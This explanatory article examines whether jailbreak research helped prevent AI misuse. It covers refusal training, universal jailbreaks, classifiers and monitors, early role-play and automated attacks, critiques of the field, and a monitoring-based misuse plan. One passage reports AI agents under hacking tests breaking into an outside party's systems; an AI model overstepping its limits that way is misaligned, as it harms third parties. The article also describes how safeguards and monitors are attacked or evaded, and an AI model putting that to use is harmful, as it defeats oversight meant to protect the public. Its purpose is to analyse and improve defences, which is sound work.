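# The case that jailbreak research helped prevent AI misuse

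## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the dispute over them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards and obtain help the developer meant to block. The word comes from early iPhone owners, who used it for removing Apple's restrictions from their phones. Jailbreak researchers find these methods, work out why they succeed, and build defences against them. The field took shape in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. By 2026 the developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were testing new models heavily against jailbreaks before release, because those models could now help with cyberattacks and perhaps with biological weapons. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much credit the research deserves for any protection that resulted.

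### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model starts out as a network that has learned to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In the process it picks up chemistry, programming and cookery, and it has no tendency to withhold any of them. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the answers that human raters or automated graders prefer. Each reward shifts the model's parameters a little. Rewarding refusals of harmful requests is called refusal training, and it was most of the protection that early chat models had. In May 2025 it was still part of the baseline that Anthropic applied to models it judged well short of being able to help with weapons.

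Refusal training mostly changes what a model will say and leaves its knowledge in place, including dangerous knowledge that someone could coax out. The same is true of newer variants, such as the "safe-completions" method that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which trains a model to give as much help as is safe instead of either answering fully or refusing.

The standard explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, and has two parts. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to be helpful, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other so that the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers nearly everything people write, but its safety training covers far fewer examples, so some inputs that the model can interpret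 look nothing like anything it was trained to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested this second idea by combining techniques that a model could resist individually, on the theory that the combination would fall outside what safety training had covered. The results supported the idea.

Both problems come from the way developers build these models, which makes them harder to fix than an ordinary software bug. Developers can train a model to resist known jailbreaks, but somebody has to find those jailbreaks first. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI wrote itself, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, refused 59% of requests. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which still left about one request in twelve that it did not refuse.

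### What counts as a jailbreak

A harmless example shows how jailbreaks work. Many chat products run on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation and the user does not normally see. Suppose these instructions tell the model to keep them private. The model refuses a direct request to reveal them, but a user gets them by asking indirectly. Anthropic's 2026 draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks excludes this trick, and the company publishes its system prompts anyway.

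*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a general definition. An attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that a safety-trained model $M_a$ would refuse and applies some transformation $T$ to produce a jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model returns an answer $R = M_a(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, where the judge is a person or program that decides whether the answer does what the original request, rather than the jailbreak prompt, asked for. A model that responds at length to the jailbreak prompt but gives the attacker nothing they wanted has therefore not been jailbroken.

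This definition covers one request at a time. Success on a single request is little evidence of danger, and much of the argument about jailbreaks is about how widely a successful one works.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the model Claude Fable 5, adds a milder category of "minor" jailbreaks, which obtain only responses that the company blocks as a precaution and considers very unlikely to do harm.

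The line between narrow and universal jailbreaks depends on the definition used. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors", without giving a numerical threshold. A company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model therefore depends partly on how it defines the term, and Anthropic itself points out that the industry has no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is.

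The distinction matters because of how people make weapons. While preparing the stronger protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists about how a model might help someone with basic technical training. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the weapon-making processes as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure", often with at least one bottleneck step. Most of the help a model could give would come through repeated exchanges over a long time. The company therefore aimed to stop attackers from using the model repeatedly, rather than to block single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, gives the same reasoning: "Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps".

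A hypothetical example shows where this argument is strong and where it is weak. Suppose a project needs twenty separate pieces of help, and a jailbreak works three times in four, independently each time. The chance that it delivers all twenty on the first try at each step is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. If the attacker can try up to three times at each step, the chance rises to about 73%. Retrying therefore makes an unreliable jailbreak much more useful, provided that the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one and nobody closes the account in the meantime. It doesn't help with a narrow jailbreak, which works at one step and fails at the next, so the attacker would need to find a new one for each step.

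The argument fits biology better than cybersecurity, where a single output can be enough to cause serious harm if it reveals a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's severity scheme lets raters raise a jailbreak's score when it yields such a flaw, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

### Uplift, and whose misbehaviour it is

How much a jailbreak matters also depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. Anthropic's scheme illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would provide large uplift. A model that found it today would provide none, because every security scanner already detects it.

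Uplift also depends on the user and on the quality of the answers. OpenAI treats a model as high-risk in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but help that greatly improves a novice's chances may be of no use to a specialist. Anthropic found in testing that some jailbreaks badly degrade the model's performance, so an attacker who uses one to get past the safeguards gains little.

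The claim that jailbreak research prevented harm concerns misuse, where a person intends harm and uses the model to cause it. A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into an outside party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. The company now plans separately for malicious users and for what it calls "unauthorized, misaligned actions" by the model. Some monitoring helps with both, but defences against jailbreaks do little about the model's own misbehaviour, since there is no hostile user to stop.

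### The layers of a deployed system

A company that runs a capable model on its own servers uses several safeguards at once. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, read requests or answers and block harmful ones during the exchange. For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that work from the model's internal activity as it writes. Companies also monitor exchanges afterwards. Anthropic's offline monitors can be more accurate than its live classifiers because no user is waiting for a reply, but they run too late to stop the exchanges they catch. OpenAI also has automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Account controls set different limits for different users. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of its classifiers, and according to OpenAI's *Safety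 overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Each layer will miss some attacks, and engineers hope the others will catch them. The most visible drawback is false positives, or harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and accepted that users would find this frustrating. Developers also cannot enforce these safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without classifiers, monitoring or an account that could be closed.

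Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider" and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to find the serious ones before malicious users do. For that it relies on red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, and on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting them. This work is the most direct link between jailbreak research and the safeguards, because the people who look for weaknesses supply the examples that defenders use to train their classifiers.

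### Early history

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon trading prompts that got around its refusals. CNBC ran a story on ChatGPT's "jailbreak" on 6 February 2023, which is cited in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of how people write such prompts. The early methods needed no technical knowledge, and many used role-play. Academic research followed. *Do Anything Now*, released in August 2023, examines jailbreaks that users had written and shared, and takes its title from the best-known role-play prompt.

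*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, introduced a different kind of attack in July 2023. Until then, people had generally devised jailbreaks themselves. Zou and colleagues wrote a program that used the internal workings of open-weight models to search for strings of text that would defeat refusals across many different requests. Some of those strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. Jailbreaking could now be automated, scored and compared, which made it possible to write many more papers about it. In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, though he also pointed to the company's classifiers as relevant work (Willison, 2026).

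The literature grew quickly after that. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 34 representative attack methods in seven families, nine of them from 2023, seventeen from 2024 and eight from 2025. They write, "Defensive efforts lag far behind attacks," and attribute this partly to attacks being easier to devise, since an attacker needs to find only one way through.

The old prompts are mostly of historical interest. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied verbatim from public sources to do poorly in 2026, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The mechanisms behind the prompts last longer, and FAR.AI built its tests largely by adapting ideas from published papers, code repositories and forums. Developers now search for jailbreaks on a very large scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks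 in GPT-5.6.

### The dispute

Critics of jailbreak research think it took too much talent and attention for what it produced. They have in mind the sort of imbalance that Xu and colleagues describe, in which researchers found new ways to break models year after year, but developers learned from most of them only that their models could still be broken. Defenders answer that the attacks led to the defences. Without safeguards that could withstand a determined attacker, they argue, companies could not have released models able to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or would have released them without adequate protection.

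The two sides disagree on several questions of fact. One is whether developers had to show that these models resisted jailbreaks before releasing them, or would have released them anyway. Another is whether the safeguards they deployed came from jailbreak research or from ordinary engineering that would have happened regardless.

The evidence so far on whether safeguards hold differs greatly between companies. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while a random search found 63 in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is harder to tell whether any of this prevented harm, because an attack that never happened leaves little evidence of why it didn't, and because, as Timm and colleagues warn, a would-be attacker whom one model refuses may turn to another.

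## The argument that jailbreak research prevented misuse

The case for jailbreak research began as a prediction. An early version is Aidan O'Gara's *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, posted in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Adversarial robustness is how well a system holds up against inputs designed to make it fail, which for a chatbot mostly means resisting jailbreaks. Other writers had discussed robustness as an aid to supervising very capable AI systems. O'Gara argued that it also mattered for stopping people from misusing them.

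### The 2023 version

O'Gara thought that AI could help people commit catastrophic acts, most convincingly biological terrorism, and that nobody could count on the models of the day to refuse. He conceded that the danger was still mostly in the future and that chatbots might be no more useful to a bioterrorist than a textbook or a search engine. But he relied on testimony to the US Congress by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who saw a substantial risk that this would change within two or three years.

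The argument assumed that the most dangerous models would be closed, meaning that users could reach them only through a company's servers. Robustness does not help with open-weight models. The argument also assumed that malicious people would be able to query the closed models. If companies became so secretive that outsiders could not use their best systems, there would be nobody to jailbreak them. O'Gara expected both assumptions to hold for the next few years.

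O'Gara spent much of the post on the concern that the problem might be hopeless. Researchers had worked on robustness for a decade, mostly with image classifiers, and Nicholas Carlini, a leading figure in the field, estimated that about 90% of published defences were roughly useless. O'Gara answered that a few methods had produced real gains, including adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. He also suspected that language models might be easier to defend, because text comes in separate words, while an image can be changed by imperceptibly small amounts. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for suspicious users, block them and update its defences.

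A defence that stops only the less capable attackers is still worth having. Most people can't devise a new attack, and someone with unlimited skill and money could train a model of their own.

O'Gara was less hopeful about using a separate monitor to get around the problem, because the monitor is usually another AI model that attackers can try to fool. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* makes the opposite case. In the comments under his own post, O'Gara estimated the cost of using human reviewers instead of automated monitors. If a subscriber paying $20 a month sends ten queries a day and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the reviewing takes 75 minutes a month. At $15 an hour, that costs $18.75, nearly the whole subscription. He argued that an automated monitor could remove almost all of this cost if attackers couldn't fool it.

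He asked only for more effort from researchers and AI companies, more money from donors, and a place for robustness in the normal portfolio of technical safety research. In the comments, he said robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers were producing. He expected the safety field to grow enormously and doubted that its few popular topics could absorb all the newcomers. A critic who says that jailbreak research took too much talent may therefore not disagree with him.

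### Anthropic's reason for building classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic gave much the same argument as a reason for building a new safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing it, links the safeguard to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic could deploy more capable models as long as its safeguards reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Because jailbreaks let users bypass safeguards, the company could not meet that condition without addressing jailbreaks. It hoped the classifiers would be enough for models that had passed the policy's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the point at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

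Amodei later gave a shorter version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He wrote that "all models can be jailbroken" and that Anthropic had therefore added a classifier for bioweapons as a second line of defence.

### The premises

The full defence has five premises:

1. Some AI models can give real help to a person planning a biological attack or a cyberattack.
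2. If a company offers such a model to the public, a universal jailbreak makes its refusal training worthless.
3. Developers therefore had to show that their models resisted universal jailbreaks before releasing them.
4. The means of doing so came out of jailbreak research.
5. The result made misuse harder than it would have been.

O'Gara argued for something close to the first two. The others are claims about what happened after he wrote.

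### Real help with an attack

Amodei's essay answers two objections to the claim that models give attackers real help. In 2023, sceptics said that a model added nothing to what an attacker could find on Google. He replies that genomes are freely available, but some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not. Sceptics then said that models offered theory but no practical help in acquiring a weapon. He replies that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several relevant areas.

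A trial could refute this premise by giving one group of non-specialists a model without safeguards, giving another group only the internet, and comparing what the two produced. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large study of this general kind, in which 527 non-specialists wrote attack plans across the four CBRN domains and 67 experts evaluated them. The study also broke the vague notion of uplift into separate thresholds that could be tested one at a time. If people with a model did no better than people without one in repeated trials, safeguards would have little to prevent. A positive result is harder to interpret, because participants can't be allowed to carry out their plans, and a convincing plan doesn't show that its writer could build a weapon.

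### What a universal jailbreak does to refusal training

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, lists what a non-expert would need from a model to gain significant uplift. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert can't check them. They must also be detailed and specific, and the model must help with the vast majority of the different questions that come up along the way. A universal jailbreak provides all of this at once. According to the paper, such jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards".

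"Worthless" is a little too strong, because refusal training stops anyone who doesn't know a working jailbreak and won't look for one. O'Gara makes the same point about partial defences. The premise is safest if limited to determined attackers, and to casual ones once someone has published a working jailbreak.

The argument would fail if jailbreaking damaged a model so badly that its answers stopped being dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave this loss of ability its name. A reliable jailbreak tax would give developers a useful safety margin, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, advise them not to base a frontier model's safety case on it.

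### Resistance as a condition of release

Anthropic's account of its most capable models fits this premise. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and said it hoped to offer that level of ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June Anthropic announced that the safeguards were strong enough and launched Claude Fable 5.

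One company's conduct doesn't establish a rule for the industry. If a developer released an equally capable model with weak safeguards and suffered no consequences, that would refute the premise as a general claim. Amodei comes close to conceding this. He writes that not every company has classifiers and that nothing requires the others to keep theirs, and he worries that companies will drop them to save money. For a single company, the evidence against the premise would be records showing that it had fixed the release date regardless of what the red teamers found, or that it relaxed its policy when the safeguards weren't ready.

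This premise is also in tension with the conclusion that the research prevented misuse. If Anthropic would have held Fable 5 back without good safeguards, then without jailbreak research the public would not have had the model, and only the small group with access could have misused it. In that case, the research's contribution was a wide release and its benefits. If the company would instead have released the model with weaker safeguards, then the research did make misuse harder, but resistance to jailbreaks was not a condition of release. Defenders can make the first claim about one model and the second about another, since companies differ, but they can't make both about the same release.

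### Where the defences came from

Sharma and colleagues used jailbreak research directly to train their classifiers. The training data included artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, some of which they rewrote using various jailbreaking techniques. They also gave a model descriptions of known techniques, had it invent new attacks, and added those attacks to the training data.

People at Anthropic had anticipated this need. In September 2024 the leader of one of its safety research groups wrote in *The Checklist* that the company would probably rely heavily on monitoring and other measures outside the model to meet its first commitments at AI Safety Level 3. *The Checklist* described adversarial robustness as the key challenge in the longer run, because the classifiers would have to catch nearly every harmful exchange without raising too many false alarms.

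The cleanest test would be to retrain the same classifiers without any of the jailbreak material. If they resisted attack equally well, the research contributed little to that resistance. The premise would also fail if models had become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work attacking models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies rejects that explanation and credits targeted effort and investment by the companies. This is limited support for the argument, because one would also expect heavy investment if capable engineers had built the safeguards without reading any of the jailbreak papers.

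### Harder than it would have been

Anthropic expects some universal jailbreaks to remain, so its goal for Fable 5 is to make them "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. By this standard, a safeguard can work even if someone eventually breaks it.

The gain disappears if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model or from an equally capable open-weight one. Timm and colleagues raise the first risk, and the second is why O'Gara's assumption about closed models still matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, defend research by outsiders and think that safeguards have made significant progress, but they expect this to help only if people report the remaining weaknesses and developers fix them.

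Publishing attacks might also have helped attackers more than defenders, since a malicious group can read the same public sources that FAR.AI used for its tests. In the comments under his post, O'Gara acknowledged this as a downside of robustness research that would grow as the stakes rose.

Even if jailbreak research made attacks harder, it prevented one only if someone would have tried. Amodei calls the possibility that no one would try the best objection to worrying about AI and bioweapons, and says he has rarely seen it raised. Disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months, and may be put off by a disease that could infect them. He answers that motives change, that ideologically driven terrorists do put in the time, and that a single attack could kill millions. These are good reasons to take precautions, but much weaker evidence that precautions have already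 stopped anyone.

### A strong version and a weak one

Defenders of jailbreak research can make a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that the resulting safeguards justify the effort spent on the whole field, including the papers that produced nothing useful. The weak claim is that some part of the field was worth the effort.

The weak version of the argument needs only a few clear cases where research led to a working safeguard. Its defenders can concede that much other research did not help. A post on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a large machine learning conference, distinguishes papers that find a new vulnerability from papers that offer a better attack on an existing one, and argues that the latter add little. Defenders of the weak version can agree. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives some idea of which work a developer thinks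 it could use. The company wants tests of whether a jailbroken model's answers would enable real harm, research on which attacks real people would find with a given amount of resources, and defences that adapt to attackers after release.

Defenders of the strong version have to show that the rest of the research was worthwhile too. Their best argument is that nobody could tell in advance which attacks would matter, and that classifiers trained on a wide range of techniques should cope better with unfamiliar ones. This argument works well for papers that found new kinds of attack but badly for the twentieth refinement of an old one, which adds little variety. They also have to consider what the same researchers would otherwise have done, which defenders of the weak version can mostly ignore. If someone traced the deployed safeguards to a handful of papers and a great deal of work inside the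 companies, the strong version would be much harder to defend, but the weak one would still hold.

Both versions also depend on what counts as jailbreak research. If the term includes the safeguards teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, the weak version is almost true by definition, because those teams built the classifiers. If it includes only academic papers on attacks, even the weak version needs evidence that the companies used those papers and would have done worse without them.

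## The arguments against it

Most critics of jailbreak research accept that jailbreaks can cause harm and that someone should study them. Some object that most of the papers taught nobody anything new, and others that the field can't tell whether it is making progress. A third group accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but thinks a company can prevent it without a jailbreak-proof model. Much of the criticism comes from people who have published on attacks themselves.

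### Papers that taught nothing new

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an ICLR post by Javier Rando, a researcher on the security of language models, separates new vulnerabilities from better attacks on old ones. He treats refusal as a security feature and a jailbreak as a tool for testing it. By that standard, the early papers were valuable because they showed that refusals fail when someone manipulates the input, that attacks found on one model work on others, and that one language model can search for jailbreaks in another.

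After that, Rando argues, academics turned jailbreaks into a new ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for years over small gains in accuracy. The typical paper he criticises makes a small change to a known method and reports a success rate 5% higher on models already known to be vulnerable. His most common example is improved role-play jailbreaks. His best evidence is that researchers testing a defence still run the original automated attack by Zou and colleagues and mostly ignore its slightly better successors.

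That evidence has a more innocent explanation, since a fixed test makes results easier to compare. Rando also doesn't count papers, so his "most" rests on his own knowledge of the literature. The survey by Xu and colleagues allows a rough check. It sorts 34 attacks into seven families, so at least 27 of them joined a family that already had a member. A paper can join an old family and still reveal a new weakness, so this count overstates Rando's case. But a survey that picks representative attacks will tend to leave out the most derivative ones.

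He supports the complaint by comparing jailbreaks with buffer overflows, an older computer security problem. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take control of the program. After the article "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" explained the method, academics did not write hundreds of papers on slightly different overflows. The important contributions were new kinds of exploitation, such as reusing code already on the machine instead of supplying one's own, and defences, such as randomising where a program keeps things in memory.

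The comparison is fair to the academics but leaves out a difference between the two problems. The defences against overflows interfered with the mechanism itself, across many programs at once. Language models have no equivalent defence, and one of the main ways to protect them is to train them on known attacks, so finding more attacks has some value. Security researchers also kept finding individual overflows for decades, but they reported them to software makers instead of trying to publish each one at a conference. This history supports moving routine jailbreak-hunting into bug reports more than it supports stopping it.

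Rando's test for an attack paper is fairly generous. He would accept one that breaks a model or defence whose makers claim it is robust, such as Circuit Breakers, which tries to interrupt a model internally as it starts to produce something harmful. He would also accept one that finds a new kind of weakness or attacks a new sort of product, such as a model that takes images as well as text or one that acts as an agent. He would reject another fictional scenario, another encoding, or a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because researchers already know that a patch leaves the underlying weakness in place. He wants a high bar for defence papers too.

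Most of the work behind the deployed safeguards passes this test. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues are a defence, and Anthropic invited hundreds of people to try to break them. People who take part in a bug bounty on a guarded model are attacking a system that its makers claim is robust, which is the first item on Rando's list.

The classifiers' training data complicates Rando's argument, because the known techniques that Sharma and colleagues drew on presumably included many of the role-play and encoding tricks that Rando wants people to stop refining. A variant that teaches a researcher nothing can still be useful for training a classifier that would have missed it. But the company could get variants more easily by having a model invent them than by collecting them from the academic literature. The model needed only descriptions of the basic kinds of attack, and one good paper on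 each would have been enough. Rando's criteria therefore don't rule out the work that the weak version of the defence relies on, but they do rule out much of the work that the strong version has to justify.

The best reply to Rando came from his own colleagues. They told him that incremental papers draw people into the field and build shared knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough, and that researchers are bad at predicting how important their own work will be. Rando largely agrees with the first point, but answers that the same people could learn as much on a more promising problem, and points to an agenda that lists hundreds. It is unclear whether they would have worked on those problems instead. A student who learned the field by writing a forgettable paper on role-play jailbreaks and then joined a safeguards team did help to prevent misuse, even though the paper itself did not.

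### Progress that nobody can measure

Rando later made a broader complaint with three co-authors, including Nicholas Carlini. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole study of attacks on language models and defences against them. It appeared in the 2026 proceedings of ICML, another of the large machine learning conferences. The paper lists Rando and Carlini, two of the field's harsher critics, as staff of Anthropic, which says it depends on the field's results.

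Rando and colleagues compare jailbreak research with a small problem about images, in which an attacker may change each pixel by a tiny fixed amount and wins if the classifier then mislabels the image. Researchers agreed on what the attacker could do and what counted as winning, and programs could find strong attacks automatically, yet after a decade of work the problem is still largely unsolved. Rando and colleagues argue that language models pose a problem that is harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that researchers risk spending another decade on it with little progress. They list seven difficulties and find six of them in jailbreak research.

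Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently at about the same time. They give the standard definition of robustness, which makes it easier to see what is missing:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d_{out}(f(x), f(\tilde{x}))$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input, $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, $f$ is the model, and $d_{out}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. $\delta^*$ is the worst change that an attacker can cause. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers look for lower and upper bounds. Any attack that works gives a lower bound, because the worst case must be at least that bad. A mathematical proof, called a certificate, gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, researchers know how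 robust the model is.

Almost every part of this fails for jailbreaks. An attacker can type anything, so $C(x)$ has no useful limits. Nobody has agreed on how to measure an answer's harm, so $d_{out}$ is vague. Certificates struggled even with large collections of images, and language models are far bigger. That leaves the lower bound, which is only as good as the attacks that produce it. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks on language models still do worse than skilled people and usually fall well short of complete success even against undefended models, so a model looks safer than it is when such an attack fails.

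A sanity check from image research fails on language models for the same reason. An attacker with no restrictions should always succeed, so if a defence survives unlimited attack, something is wrong with the test. But unlimited automated attacks on language models often fail even when a patient human can break the same model.

Both groups relied on other people's results instead of running new experiments for these papers, and the most telling results are historical. Researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence got past more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues. The flawed defences often failed standard tests that already existed when the defences were published. Schwinn and colleagues expect researchers to catch fewer flawed defences for language models, because testing a rival's defence now takes much more time and computing power.

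The evidence about scoring is nearly as bad. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded, and Schwinn and colleagues cite work that found such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that earlier benchmarks overrated the danger of low-quality answers. A defence that filters answers using a model much like the judge will score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers the judge would have marked as harmful and misses the ones the judge would have missed. Some benchmarks also count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it.

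In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of noise through each stage of a test, from the choice of questions to the final judgement. They conclude that it sometimes makes it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Four of the six authors also worked on the paper by Schwinn and colleagues, so the two papers are best counted as one body of opinion.

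These arguments give strong reason to distrust the numbers in any single jailbreak paper, but weaker reason to think that nothing has improved. Even Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones. They argue that developers have reduced ordinary failures but "barely improved" the worst case, which is the one that matters when a single success could be a disaster.

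One answer to these critics is that a safeguard can meet a practical target that has no formal definition. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that when the company first committed to its standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and that the aim was to change this. An outsider can check such a target by trying to find a universal jailbreak and recording how long it takes, without first defining "harmful" for every case. Anthropic does concede part of the critics' point, saying that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe and that its standard is therefore largely qualitative.

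Later evidence also counts against the strongest reading of "not making any progress". Both papers date from February 2025, three months before Anthropic switched on its new protections. Noisy judging could blur a difference of a few points between models, but it seems unlikely to explain why Timm and colleagues found dozens of universal jailbreaks in one model and none in two others in July 2026. Their counts are lower bounds, because a search can miss jailbreaks. Their tests come fairly close to the shared leaderboards that Schwinn and colleagues asked for, though the models were closed.

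Schwinn and colleagues offer the other good answer themselves, in a section on arguments against their position. A language model outputs text, which a second model can read and judge for danger, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which contains nothing to inspect for signs of attack. They cite the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues as an example with strong results. Their paper, one of the main ones on the field's lack of progress, therefore makes a partial exception for the safeguard on which the defenders' case depends.

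The objection is stronger when the question is whether jailbreak research deserves credit. After Zou and colleagues published their automated attack in 2023, it soon stopped working on some commercial models. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the developers fixed something fundamental or just added a filter. Rando and colleagues have the same worry on a larger scale. They accept that complicated, partly secret defence systems have protected users, but such systems also stop outsiders from testing them rigorously. A company can make its systems safer this way without anyone outside learning why. That is enough to support the claim that misuse became harder, but crediting jailbreak research requires knowing which part of the system was responsible.

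The remedies in these papers wouldn't help much with that. Schwinn and colleagues want academics to concentrate on small, checkable problems, such as whether an attack can make an open model reveal a key that its developers trained it to withhold. They think universities are unlikely to lead on securing the largest systems. Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined problems, but they accept the study of messy real-world attacks where the harm is clear and immediate. This would probably make for better science, but it would take academic work further from the products that a terrorist might use. Schwinn and colleagues admit that some simple weaknesses were found only because people probed real models by hand.

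### Stopping misuse without robust models

The remaining objection began as a comment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on Aidan O'Gara's 2023 post. Greenblatt agreed with nearly everything in the post but thought O'Gara underestimated the alternatives. He expanded the comment into *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, with some contributions from his colleague Buck Shlegeris. They wanted a plan that would work even if future models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time.

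The plan for biology starts from a guess about the attacker. Redwood Research imagines a small team without top expertise that keeps getting stuck, perhaps like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Such a team would need hundreds of queries, possibly thousands, to get the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would give a company many chances to notice.

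The company would first remove the riskiest biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data, and check that the model is weak in those areas. Customers who need that knowledge would use a separate model through a separate service. They would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price, to cover the cost of checking and discourage casual use. Several different AI monitors would then check the traffic. Some might receive only the question, some only the answer, and some a paraphrase or a version with parts removed, so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious 1% or so. The company would permanently ban anyone caught seeking a weapon or just trying to jailbreak the model, and would report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

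The arithmetic is the most persuasive part. Suppose that monitors catch each dangerous query only 5% of the time and flag one innocent query in a thousand, and that an attack needs 100 queries. The chance that all 100 go undetected is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time. Even monitors this weak are good enough, because one detection ends the attempt.

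The calculation assumes that an attacker needs many queries and that each query has an independent chance of being caught. If an attacker needs only ten queries, the chance of detection falls to about 40%. Greenblatt says that this might be a crux, though he doubts that a few good answers would help a bioterrorist much. The second assumption fails if an attacker finds a way to fool all the monitors and keeps using it. If one attacker in ten had such a method, the company could never catch more than 90% of them. To guard against this, the plan keeps attackers from learning that they have failed until the company bans them, so they should get little chance to practise.

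Even if 99.4% of serious attempts were stopped, 200 attempts would produce about one success. Greenblatt's answer is a tripwire. If more than three FBI investigations are open, the company either closes the biology service or spends much more on checking.

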